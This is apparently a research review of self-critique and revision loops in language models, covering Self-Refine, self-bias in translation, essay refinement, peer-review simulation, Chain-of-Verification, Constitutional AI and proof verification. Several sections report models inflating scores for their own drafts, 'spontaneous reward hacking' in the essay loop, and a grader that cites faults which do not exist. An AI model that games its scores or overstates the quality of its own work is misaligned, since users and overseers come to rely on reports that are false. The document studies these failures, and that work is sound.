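The alternative was a gate, a small program that uses the first answer and the model's confidence in it to decide whether to request a revision. The results varied widely.

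| Model and task | Keep every answer | Revise every answer | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, reading | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, cause and effect | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

For Qwen2.5, the gate kept useful changes and blocked many harmful ones. For Llama, almost all of the gain came from revision itself. Its first score on school arithmetic was only 17.4%, which suggests that the set-up restricted the first answer, so the second pass may have helped partly by giving the model another chance to reason. For Qwen3-Coder, the gate eliminated the entire 27.6-point gain. Zhang considers the gate results exploratory, because it can't be confirmed from the surviving records that the test questions were always separate from those used to tune the gates.

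Asking the model to decide can also fail. In one arithmetic test, OLMo-3 7B had to reply "keep" or "change". It chose to keep 869 answers and gave no usable decision on another 432, which the procedure also kept. Only 533 of its 1,319 answers were right. Its score stayed the same because it never changed an answer, not because corrections and new errors cancelled out.

A gate also needs an outside signal during training, because it learns from examples with known right answers. To train one for complaint letters, someone would first have to judge which revisions improved the letters.

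## When the model judges its own writing

A program can check whether a paragraph contains a given word, but not whether a revised letter of complaint is more persuasive than the original. Someone has to compare the two drafts. Because people are slow and expensive, researchers and users often have a language model do it, and in a reflection loop this is often the same model that wrote both drafts.

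Suppose a judge's score for a text is its true quality plus some bias. After a revision,

change in score = change in quality + change in bias

If a judge overrates a draft and its revision by the same amount, the bias cancels out when the two are compared. The comparison is skewed if the judge overrates the revision more, which is a real risk when the same model writes and judges. A model that mistakes elevated language for depth will add such language when it revises, then rate the revision higher because of it.

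### Who judged Self-Refine's rewrites

The early case for self-critique in open-ended writing rests largely on preferences between drafts. In one of Self-Refine's examples, a user says they are interested in playing table tennis, and the model replies that it must be a great way to socialise and stay active. The model then criticises this reply for giving no information about the game and showing little understanding of the user. Its second reply mentions quick reflexes and hand-eye coordination, and asks whether the user has played before. Many people would prefer the second reply, though no test could confirm that it is better.

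Madaan and colleagues had people choose between the first draft and the refined version of some of the outputs, without telling them which was which. They also used GPT-4 as a stand-in for human preference. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first draft won, then the share that the refined version won.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | 36.4% / 63.6% | 40.1% / 59.9% | 25.4% / 74.6% |
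| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 8.8% / 30.4% | 11.4% / 43.2% | 3.8% / 36.2% |
| Inventing acronyms | 41.6% / 56.4% | 27.2% / 37.2% | 30.4% / 56.0% |

For dialogue, the two shares add up to 100%, so GPT-4's refined replies won about three comparisons in four. Madaan and colleagues report the gap between the shares, 49.2 points, as the improvement. Choosing at random would have given each version 50%, so the refined replies did 24.6 points better than chance. For the other tasks, the shares add up to less than 100%, presumably because the remaining comparisons were ties.

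The main results do not separate people's choices from GPT-4's. GPT-4 agreed with people 82% of the time on sentiment, 71% on dialogue and 68% on acronyms. Choosing between two texts at random would match people's choices half the time, so 68% is only 18 points above chance. Where GPT-4 judged the texts in the right-hand column, it was judging its own writing.

The content of the feedback seemed to matter on one task, sentiment reversal, where ChatGPT scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and zero with none. GPT-3.5's scores on acronyms were much closer together, at 56.4%, 54.0% and 48.0% respectively.

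### Asking the model to choose

In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang and colleagues reran most of these tasks and had the same model score every version. For acronyms and dialogue, the model often scored a refined version lower than the one before. This suggests that either some rounds did not improve the text or the model could not recognize the improvement.

They also had the model choose directly between a refined version and the version before it. It chose the refined version in 58.7% of cases for sentiment reversal, 52.4% for dialogue and 46.5% for acronyms. They found that the sentiment rewrites just became more and more positive. When the task was to make code more readable, the model preferred the refined code 53.3% of the time, and the variable names just became longer and more descriptive.

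These percentages do not directly contradict the original ones. Madaan and colleagues compared refined outputs with first drafts, while Jiang and colleagues compared each version with the previous one, and several small improvements can add up to a visible difference. But the model slightly preferred its earlier acronyms, so its judgements did not support revising them.

The main experiment by Jiang and colleagues tests the same ability without revision. Like Song and colleagues, they measured how much better a model's chosen answers were than its average answer. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests whose answers GPT-4 scored from 0 to 10, this gap ranged from −0.51 to +0.19 points across 13 models and averaged −0.06. Across all the tasks, which also included mathematics, trivia and questions that invite misconceptions, only two comparisons showed a statistically significant advantage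 for the chosen answers.

The strongest models mostly had small positive differences, and a test like this can easily miss a small ability. The small Qwen models that Motwani and colleagues tested did pick better stories than random choice would, though they compared every pair of stories instead of choosing once from a list.

### How far a model overrates itself

A judge that can't tell two drafts apart at least doesn't favour the revision. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, found a more harmful pattern, in which models overrate their own text by a growing amount as they revise it. They call this self-bias and measure it in two ways. Let xᵢ be the model's score for its i-th text minus the true score. Then

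bias = average of all xᵢ

A positive value means that the model overrates itself. Because a few large errors can offset many small ones, Xu and colleagues add a measure of lopsidedness called distance skewness:

skewness = 1 − (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ|) / (sum of |xᵢ + xⱼ|)

Both sums run over all pairs of errors, including each error paired with itself. If the errors are +2 and −2, the skewness is 0 because overrating and underrating are symmetrical. If every error is +3, the skewness is 1. Errors of −1, −1, −1 and +3 have a bias of zero but a skewness of 0.33, because the model usually underrates slightly and occasionally overrates by much more.

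The most detailed results are for translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, with 100 sentences per language. The model marks the errors in its translation, then revises it. Each minor error subtracts 1 point and each major error subtracts 5, down to a minimum score of −25. For most of the experiment, the "true" score came from BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation. As a check, one graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations per model before revision and 50 after ten rounds.

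| Model | Student's score, before → after | Model's own score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 |

GPT-4's scores for its own translations rose by 6.4 points to nearly perfect, while the student's scores showed no change. The whole gain was therefore an increase in bias, from 8.1 to 14.6 points. GPT-3.5's bias grew less, but only because the model had rated its translations as almost faultless from the start. One student rating 50 sentences is a small check, though BLEURT also showed no real improvement.

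For example, one reference translation describes four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. GPT-4 instead wrote about four rats without diabetes that had developed it, and both the student and GPT-4 scored this translation at −11. Two revisions changed "without diabetes" to "non-diabetic" and "added" to "elaborated". The student still scored the translation at −11, but GPT-4 now scored it at zero, which is a perfect score.

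Part of the rise comes from the procedure, which accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. This favours the texts that the model overrates most. Xu and colleagues isolated the effect by having models write several translations and keep the one they scored highest, with no revision. The bias of a small Llama 2 model rose from 8.75 points with one translation to 20.9 with the best of 32.

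On the word-list task, the models improved, but they overestimated by how much. A sentence succeeded only if it contained every word on its list. GPT-3.5's success rate rose from around 2% to 20% by about the fifth round. Unlike Self-Refine's original prompt, the first prompt here explicitly asked for all the words, so a requirement added later cannot explain the gain. But the experiment did not include a plain retry for comparison. The models' estimates of their success rose much faster than the true rate. After the fifth round, the true rate levelled off but the bias kept growing. Bias also grew over the rounds in mathematics, where the models increasingly judged wrong solutions to be right.

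### Better English, same mistakes

All three models' Yoruba translations scored higher for fluency and understandability on UniEval, another automatic measure, as the rounds went on. The revisions were easier to read but no closer to the original meaning. Someone who knows no Yoruba would notice only the better English, and might trust a mistranslation more because it reads well. No people rated the fluency, so this finding depends on the automatic measure.

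A further experiment suggests that models give higher scores to text in their own style. Xu and colleagues had a separate translation system translate 100 Yoruba sentences, then asked each model to paraphrase the translations without trying to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the original translations. Paraphrasing lowered the quality, but the models scored the text as if it had improved. This doesn't prove that the match in style caused the higher scores, since a paraphrase may also be smoother in ways that any model would score highly.

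The models could repair their translations when they had better feedback. Xu and colleagues replaced the self-critique with comments from a program that had access to the reference translation. The program gave the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correct wording. With these comments, BLEURT scores rose for all three models over five rounds. In the example about the mice, GPT-4 ended up writing about four-month-old mice that had been diabetic, and the student's score rose from −11 to −1. The self-critique loop was therefore limited mostly by poor error detection, and a judge that reported success made the problem worse.

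Using a larger model helped a little. The bias of the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, levelled off after the fifth round, while the two smaller models' bias kept growing.

### Five rounds on a college essay

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) applied the self-refinement loop to personal essays for college applications. Unlike translations, these essays have no reference to compare with, and their quality is much more a matter of opinion. "Reward hacking" means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Researchers usually see it when they train a model against an imperfect score, but this study involved no training.

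They started with 23 essays that applicants had written before chatbots were common. One model played two roles, in this order:

1. As judge, it scored the essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score, and suggested improvements.
2. As author, it rewrote the essay using those comments.
3. The judge scored the new version, and the cycle continued for five rewrites.

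Both roles were given the same written criteria and two scored sample essays. Neither was told that the other was a language model. Each role was given either one or three previous rounds of the exchange, and the four combinations produced 92 sequences of essays for GPT-3.5 and 92 for GPT-4.

Pan and colleagues were unusually careful in collecting human ratings. They hired 23 native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject, and first tested them on essays of known quality. Three of them scored each essay using the same criteria as the model. No rater saw two versions of the same essay from one sequence, so nobody could favor a draft just because it came later.

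With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores either stopped improving after the first rewrite or fell in the last few rounds. Applicants using this loop might therefore have done well to stop after one rewrite, though the judge's scores would have given them reason to continue.

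Pan and colleagues also had a second copy of the judge score the essays one at a time, without seeing the earlier drafts and comments. Its scores stayed close to the human scores. GPT-3.5 could evidently assess these essays about as people did, but stopped doing so once it was part of the exchange.

Pan and colleagues found that sharing the history mattered more than its length. The judge's scores diverged from the raters' when author and judge both saw one previous round, and diverged further when both saw three. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They think a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way, so the author makes changes that only the judge scores higher.

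That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Each combination contains only 23 essays, and a gap can lose statistical significance without disappearing. A judge that has just suggested adding more vivid detail may also reward the next draft for including it, whether or not it improved the essay. This would explain why the isolated judge was more accurate, but not why different histories helped.

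GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less so. Human scores lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds and then rose, so the later rewrites may have been real improvements. Two models are too few to show whether inflation changes with capability. Whatever the cause, the isolated judge's results are another reason to assess each draft in a new conversation.

### Judging drafts without knowing their order

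A judge might also raise its scores because it expects later drafts to be better. Koshkin, Dai and colleagues (2025) considered this possibility in *MARGEN*, when they built a system in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes, reviews and revises market reports. The reviewer's scores rose from about 7 for clarity and 8 for layout to 10 for both within four rounds.

To test whether the reviewer was merely rewarding later versions, one experiment had the model compare two versions of a report without telling it which came first. Across 20 reports, it consistently preferred the later one, so it's unlikely that the model favored later versions just because it expected them to be better. But the same model wrote and judged the reports, so the test can't rule out that it applied the same mistaken taste to both tasks.

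Two people then scored the 20 finished reports, and their average scores correlated with the model's at 0.6, an encouraging sign that the model can rank reports. The judges in the trick-question experiment also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But the two people did not score any early drafts, so their ratings don't measure how much revision helped. Koshkin and colleagues say that a brief inspection showed the later reports were clearly better, which is believable, since the first drafts had overlapping text in figures and left out important findings. However, some revisions did not do what the reviewer asked. For example, when the reviewer asked for a larger figure, the writer raised its resolution instead.

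### Newer models as reviewers

Having a different model review the writing removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the scores can still mislead. *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the peer review of machine learning papers, and its current version uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the main reviewer. DeepSeek models wrote and revised papers. Human-written papers that had scored below the acceptance threshold were also revised, guided by the reviewer model's feedback.

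The average score GPT-5.5 gave these human-written papers rose from 4.99 to 5.29 out of 10 after one revision, and scores from two other reviewing models rose by a similar amount. Since the papers were chosen for their low scores, regression to the mean could account for some of the increase. Li and colleagues did not have unrevised papers reviewed again for comparison.

They did check whether the revisions had dealt with the criticisms. In 22 pairs of original and revised papers, they collected the complaints that appeared in the first reviews but not in the second, and excluded those that rewriting could not fix, such as requests for new experiments. Two people compared the papers and found that the revisions had addressed 81 of the remaining 174 complaints, or 47%.

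Li and colleagues regard this as consistent with the higher scores, and repairing 81 faults is a real achievement. But the other 93 complaints disappeared from the reviews although nobody had fixed the problems, possibly because a new review raises different points from the last one. An author who treated a complaint's disappearance as proof of repair would be wrong more than half the time.

Scores also rose when only the style changed. When a model polished 40% of a set of human-written papers, with instructions to preserve the content, their average score went from 5.69 to 5.94. In another comparison, the reviewing models scored papers written by DeepSeek higher than human papers on the same topics. Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the model's paper and showed them to computer scientists who did not know who wrote each paper. The scientists preferred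 the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the model's in 33.3%. Because those were the pairs where the reviewer was most likely to have been too generous, the result shows that large errors occur but not how common they are.

The newest models still have this problem. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The group's November report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. That comparison was between a model's work and a person's, so it does not show that the models would prefer their second drafts to their first. But it does mean that a model's approval of its own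 draft is still poor evidence that the draft is good.

### What blind readers prefer

People who don't know which version is the revision provide a much better test, and in one large comparison they clearly favoured the revised text. In *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models revised machine learning papers for up to 120 steps, always continuing from the highest-scoring version. The models could change the wording but not the tables of results. Three researchers or engineers, all with a relevant doctorate or working towards one, then compared each revised paper with the original.

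| Raters who preferred the revision | Pairs of papers |
|---|---|
| Three of three | 174 |
| Two of three | 113 |
| One of three | 65 |
| None | 12 |

In 287 of 364 pairs (79%), most of the expert readers preferred the revision. Revisions won 813 of the 1,092 individual votes (74%). This is strong evidence that model revision can improve prose in expert readers' judgment, even in papers that were already good enough to submit to leading conferences.

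The loop's criteria came from outside, so this result is not evidence for unaided revision. Before revising anything, Zhao and colleagues used 26,707 papers with known citation counts to search for a list of criteria that predicted how often a paper would be cited. They report that removing this list cut the average gain for borderline papers from 3.33 points to 1.24. But those points are scores on the same list, so a loop that revised toward it was bound to score higher. Raters never saw the papers revised without the list, and might have liked them just as much.

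Readers in a blind comparison can say which of two papers is clearer, but they may not notice that a revision has changed what the author meant. Zhao and colleagues instructed the model not to change the scientific content, but acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the content stayed the same.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, show that this concern is justified. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision, and gave the essays and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise. To measure changes in meaning, they mapped each text to a point in a space where similar texts are close together. The students' revisions moved the essays a short way in varied directions, while the models' moved them much further and mostly in the same direction,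 even when the models were told to correct only the grammar.

One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit kept the conclusion that America was not ready, but changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edited sentence is grammatical, but the reason now contradicts the conclusion.

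These measures show how much a text changed but not whether it got worse, and a change of style can register as a change of meaning. The students may also have revised too little. Still, in general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives, while the students changed the frequency of most kinds of words by less than 5%.

Asking authors whether they are satisfied may not reveal the loss either. In a companion study, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, some of them with access to a chatbot. Those who let it write much of the text found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people without a chatbot did, but were about as satisfied. They had chosen how much to rely on the chatbot, so other differences between the groups may have affected their answers. Evaluating a revised essay well would therefore require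 asking a blind reader which version is better and, separately, asking the author whether the revision still says what they meant.

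## Where unaided revision has improved open-ended work

In some experiments on open-ended work, models improved their own text by reviewing it. In the most convincing ones, the model answers a different and easier question on the second pass than on the first.

### Checking a biography fact by fact

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had Llama 65B, an early open model from Meta, write short biographies and then check them in four steps:

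1. The model drafts the biography.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that test the claims in it, such as when a certain war started and ended.
3. It answers the questions.
4. It rewrites the biography in light of the answers.

The model had no search engine, so it received no outside signal, but worked examples in the prompts showed it how to carry out the steps.

The method has three versions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in the prompt. The factored version puts each question in a separate prompt without the draft. The third adds a step in which the model compares each answer with the draft and notes any contradiction. An automatic fact-checker with access to reference documents scored the results.

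| Version | Share of facts supported | Facts per biography | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factored, with comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The last two columns are approximate because they are products of the two averages before them. They show that the gain came from removing false statements. The best version cut unsupported facts by about half and removed only about half a supported fact per biography. Deleting facts at random would have left the share at 55.9%, so the model must have been detecting its errors.

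Hiding the draft matters because language models tend to repeat what is already in their context, including errors such as a wrong birthplace. In one printed example, a list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton, but the answer to a separate question about her birthplace is Chicago. On a harder list task, open questions also led to more accurate lists than yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim put to it in yes-or-no form, whether or not it was true.

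Still, hiding the draft accounts for only part of the gain in the biographies. It added 2.9 points to the joint version, and the explicit comparison added another 7.7.

Results on a set of simpler questions show why the checks can work. When the model listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were correct. When it answered a separate question about each name, about 70% of its answers were correct. Checking was easier than producing here because recalling a named person's birthplace is easier than finding names from a city. The version that answered the questions without seeing the draft raised the share of correct names from 17% to 36%, but it also reduced the average number of correct names per list from 0.59 to 0.38.

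All these tests used the model's first draft as the control. Shorter text alone probably doesn't explain the higher scores, because cutting another model's biographies to ten sentences raised their score by only 1.4 points. But Dhuliawala and colleagues did not try a plain rewrite, a request to include only facts the model was sure of, or a baseline using the same amount of compute. A system with a search engine also still did better on very rare facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise notes that in specialised fields such as engineering, a model that checks a claim against its own faulty knowledge may confirm the error.

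### Making harmful replies harmless

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model revise its own replies to match written principles. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. When a user asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked it to identify what was harmful in its reply and rewrite the reply to remove that content. They repeated this up to four times, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random.

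A preference model, trained to predict which of two replies people would choose, scored the results. The harmlessness score rose with every revision, while the helpfulness score fell. Some loss of helpfulness is expected when the user asks for something harmful, such as help breaking into someone's wifi. Bai and colleagues advise caution about the later gains because the preference model's scores become less reliable at the high end. In the samples they read, the first revision had almost always removed most of the harm, and the benefit of further revisions was less obvious.

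Bai and colleagues also tested whether the model needed to write the critique, by asking it to revise its reply directly. Writing a critique first made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. They kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

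This comparison is a fair test of the critique, because the instruction to rewrite already specifies what to remove, but it is a much weaker test of unaided revision as a whole. The principles are criteria that people wrote, and the model received them only at the revision stage, so asking for a harmless reply in the first prompt might have achieved much the same result.

The revised replies were useful as training material. Bai and colleagues trained a new model on them, along with ordinary helpful replies. Crowdworkers who compared it with other models in conversation found it less harmful than the helpful model that had written the revisions, but also less helpful.

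### Rewriting summaries

The large models may have needed no written critique because harmful advice is easy to spot. An omission in a summary is harder to notice. In an example from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a model summarised a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, omitting that it was in a video game. After a critique of this omission, the revised summary placed the kingdom in Minecraft.

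OpenAI's researchers trained the models in this study on human-written summaries, critiques and revisions. The model received no outside signal about a particular summary when revising it, but it had learned from human examples what a useful critique looks like. It could also keep its original summary if it rated the revision lower.

Large models' revised summaries were better than their originals, with or without a critique. For small models, revision had little effect either way. Revisions with a critique beat those without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. The paper describes these results as somewhat noisy.

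The critiques did less well against baselines that used similar amounts of computation. Choosing the best of eight new summaries, again by the model's own rating, worked about as well as choosing the best of several critiques and revising once. Writing eight direct revisions and choosing the best appeared to work better than either. So the large models could improve their summaries unaided, but writing critiques was not clearly the best use of the extra computation.

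The critiques were more clearly useful to people. Labellers looked for faults in summaries that other labellers had deliberately made misleading. They found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. This is good evidence that the critiques identified real faults, even if the model could not always use them well.

Self-Refine did badly in a later test on news summaries. In *ModeX*, Choi and Li (2026) compared four rounds of it with single attempts by a Qwen and a Llama model. They scored the summaries with ROUGE measures, which count the words or phrases shared with a reference summary. They also tested their own method, ModeX, which generates several summaries and keeps the one most typical of the group.

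| Method | Qwen, shared words | Llama, shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, average of 16 | 32.95 | 33.97 |
| Self-Refine | 29.76 | 23.97 |
| ModeX, 4 summaries | 33.41 | 35.01 |
| ModeX, 16 summaries | 34.28 | 35.79 |

None of these methods used an outside signal. ModeX extends voting to texts that never match exactly, so it provides an equal-compute baseline for open-ended writing. It links the summaries by the words and short phrases they share, splits them into two groups, keeps the larger one, and repeats this until no clear division remains. It then picks the summary most similar to the others in the last group. With four summaries, Choi and Li estimate that this uses roughly as much compute as Self-Refine.

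The table probably exaggerates how much worse the refined summaries were. ROUGE measures word overlap, which ModeX also uses to choose summaries, and a refined summary can lose points for being longer or using different words. For Qwen, the summaries that a separate reward model rated highest scored only 33.46, below the ones ModeX chose, so the two measures of quality rank summaries differently. The refined outputs may also have contained stray remarks. On programming tasks, Qwen's pass rate fell from about 70% to 26% after Self-Refine, which looks more like broken formatting than bad judgement. The experiment therefore does not support Self-Refine on summaries, but readers might have rated the rewrites more favourably.

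### Proofs written in prose

A mathematical proof written in ordinary language has no single correct version to compare it against, since two correct proofs of the same theorem can take entirely different routes. Someone has to read each one to know whether it works. But the standard is much clearer than for a letter or a summary, because every step must follow from what came before.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a reflection loop for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The same model solves and checks:

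1. It writes a solution, then reviews and improves it.
2. With a new prompt that casts it as a strict grader, it goes through the solution step by step and lists every problem. It labels each one a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the claim may be true but the reasoning is incomplete.
3. It can review this list and delete complaints that are mistaken.
4. It revises the solution, and the checking starts again.

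The loop accepts a solution only after it passes the check five times. It rejects a solution if serious problems keep appearing.

The loop solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had earlier let the same models make 32 attempts per problem and choose one to submit. The chosen attempts earned between 21.4% and 38.1% of the points.

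In the final runs, Gemini received no outside signal about its solutions. Huang and Yang had given it a hint on two of the problems in the first experiments, but it later solved both without hints. They also required rigour from the first prompt, so a requirement added later can't explain the gain either.

But the comparison does not give both sides equal compute. Huang and Yang report running the whole procedure "some number of times" until it produced a solution, and each run contains many calls to the model. They also say that a single attempt by Gemini nearly always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens, which was too few for a typical problem. The first round of self-improvement therefore helped partly by giving the model more tokens to finish its solution. A fairer baseline would have let the model continue for just as long without criticising its work.

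MathArena also ran the published code on a 2025 competition for university students, held after the code's release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the loop, and the higher score would have placed it third among 434 human contestants. This is stronger evidence that the whole procedure works, because outsiders tested it on new problems. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the critique rather than the extra computation.

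Passing five checks is reassuring only if the checks can fail for different reasons. If a grader randomly misses a given flaw 30% of the time, the flaw will survive five checks in about 1 case in 400. A grader that misunderstands the mathematics may miss the flaw every time. Huang and Yang say that the grader rarely overlooked critical errors, but they base this on long use and did not measure it.

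Developers have since applied loops of this kind to research problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aletheia, a Google system with a generator, a verifier and a reviser. Aletheia solved six of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. It also searches the mathematical literature, as *Turing Agent* (2026) notes, so it does not work unaided.

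*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports a newer case. GPT-6 Astra found no proof of one result in algebraic geometry, even with an expert guiding it. Pharos, a system of cooperating agents built on the same model, found a new proof in 20 hours without help. However, the comparison covers only one problem, the amounts of computation were very unequal, and agents in such a group do much more than criticise drafts.

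### Training a model to grade itself honestly

Huang and Yang's method relies on prompts alone, but researchers can also train a model to revise, which is easiest where the correct answers are known. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to make outputs that earn a high reward more likely. On competition mathematics, revising its own answers without outside help raised the trained model's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points.

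Most of that improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Training cut the rate at which right answers became wrong from 15.8% to 1.4%, and raised the rate at which the model fixed wrong answers from 9.5% to 14.5%. After training on one set of programming exercises, the model also gained 12.2 points from revision on a second set.

It seems important that the model practises on its own mistakes. Another model, trained instead on ready-made pairs of first and second attempts, became nearly as good at repairing programs that someone else supplied, but the training made it worse at revising its own.

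SCoRe uses known answers during training, so it can't be applied directly to tasks without them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the answer key with a rubric for proofs. A complete and rigorous proof earns 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions earns 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw earns 0.

The proof-writing model was trained because prompting had failed. When prompted to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to rate the proof correct, even when a separate grading model easily found flaws. It could fix those flaws once the grader had identified them, so its weakness was in finding them.

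They began with the grader. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs, and the grader earned a reward for matching their scores. If the expert's score is s and the grader's is s′, the reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This left a loophole, because a grader could give a bad proof the right score while citing faults that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had the experts rate the grader's comments too, and trained a second model to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's rating, R_meta. On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the comments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

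Next they trained the proof writer. It had to produce a proof and then a critique of that proof, ending in a score. Its reward was

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta)

R_format is 1 if the reply follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. R_proof is the grader's score for the proof. R_score now measures how close the writer's score for its own proof is to the grader's score, and R_meta is the rating of the writer's critique. If the layout is right and the critique earns full marks, the rewards are as follows.

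| Grader's score for the proof | Writer's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A writer with a worthless proof receives a reward of 0 if it says the proof is correct and 0.24 if it says the proof is wrong. It can receive much more by finding and fixing the flaw before submitting, so the reward encourages it to correct a bad proof rather than just describe it accurately.

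As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, so the grader needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues generated many critiques of each new proof and had models vote on whether the critiques were valid. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the human labels entirely.

The next test of revision used 31 problems proposed for the 2024 Olympiad. The writer revised its proof until it gave itself full marks or had made eight attempts, and repeated this process 32 times per problem. Average scores rose substantially as more attempts were allowed. The proofs the writer rated highest also scored well above its average proof, so its self-ratings were informative.

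The writer received no outside signal during these revisions, though its training had relied on a good deal of human judgement. The revisions were compared with the first attempt, which was limited to 128,000 tokens, so later attempts again gave the writer more room as well as criticism. Shao and colleagues scored the results with their own grader. The writer had started its training as a copy of that grader, so the two may miss the same flaws.

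A much larger search started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 critiques of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Human experts checked the results. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90, and solved five of the six Olympiad problems from 2025. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. That is perhaps the best result for self-critique in this experiment, since a user who gets an incomplete proof also learns where the gap is. Shao and colleagues did not test how well the model would have done by using the same amount of computation only to write new proofs.

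Training a model to check its work may also improve its first drafts. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to judge their own solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and used far fewer tokens. Training models to solve problems did not make them correspondingly better at judging their solutions.

DeepSeekMath's rubric could in principle be replaced with one for essays or reports, but experts would first have to agree on scores, which is difficult. Mathematicians can usually settle whether a step in a proof follows, while the models that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested in RubricBench often missed what people wanted from an ordinary answer.

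### When a computer checks the proof

All the proofs above are written in prose, and people or language models judged them. A proof assistant such as Lean instead checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The result is an external signal, usually with error messages that locate the fault. *Turing Agent* distinguishes review by a language model from formal checking in this way.

When a prose proof is translated into Lean, the program can check whether the formal proof is valid, but not whether it proves the same theorem as the original. Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization*, scored translations on both. A translation that Lean rejected scored zero. One that passed got the average of three ratings from a model judge, for preserving the logic, describing the right mathematical objects, and being clear and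 concise.

They compared six rounds of refinement with eight independent attempts, keeping the highest-scoring version in each case. The refining model saw Lean's error messages.

| Model | Competition problems, refined | Competition problems, best of 8 | University problems, refined | University problems, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover 7B | 44.7% | 68.8% | 12.2% | 25.9% |
| Goedel-Prover 8B | 57.5% | 66.2% | 19.9% | 27.3% |
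| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 45.2% | 19.5% | 14.5% |

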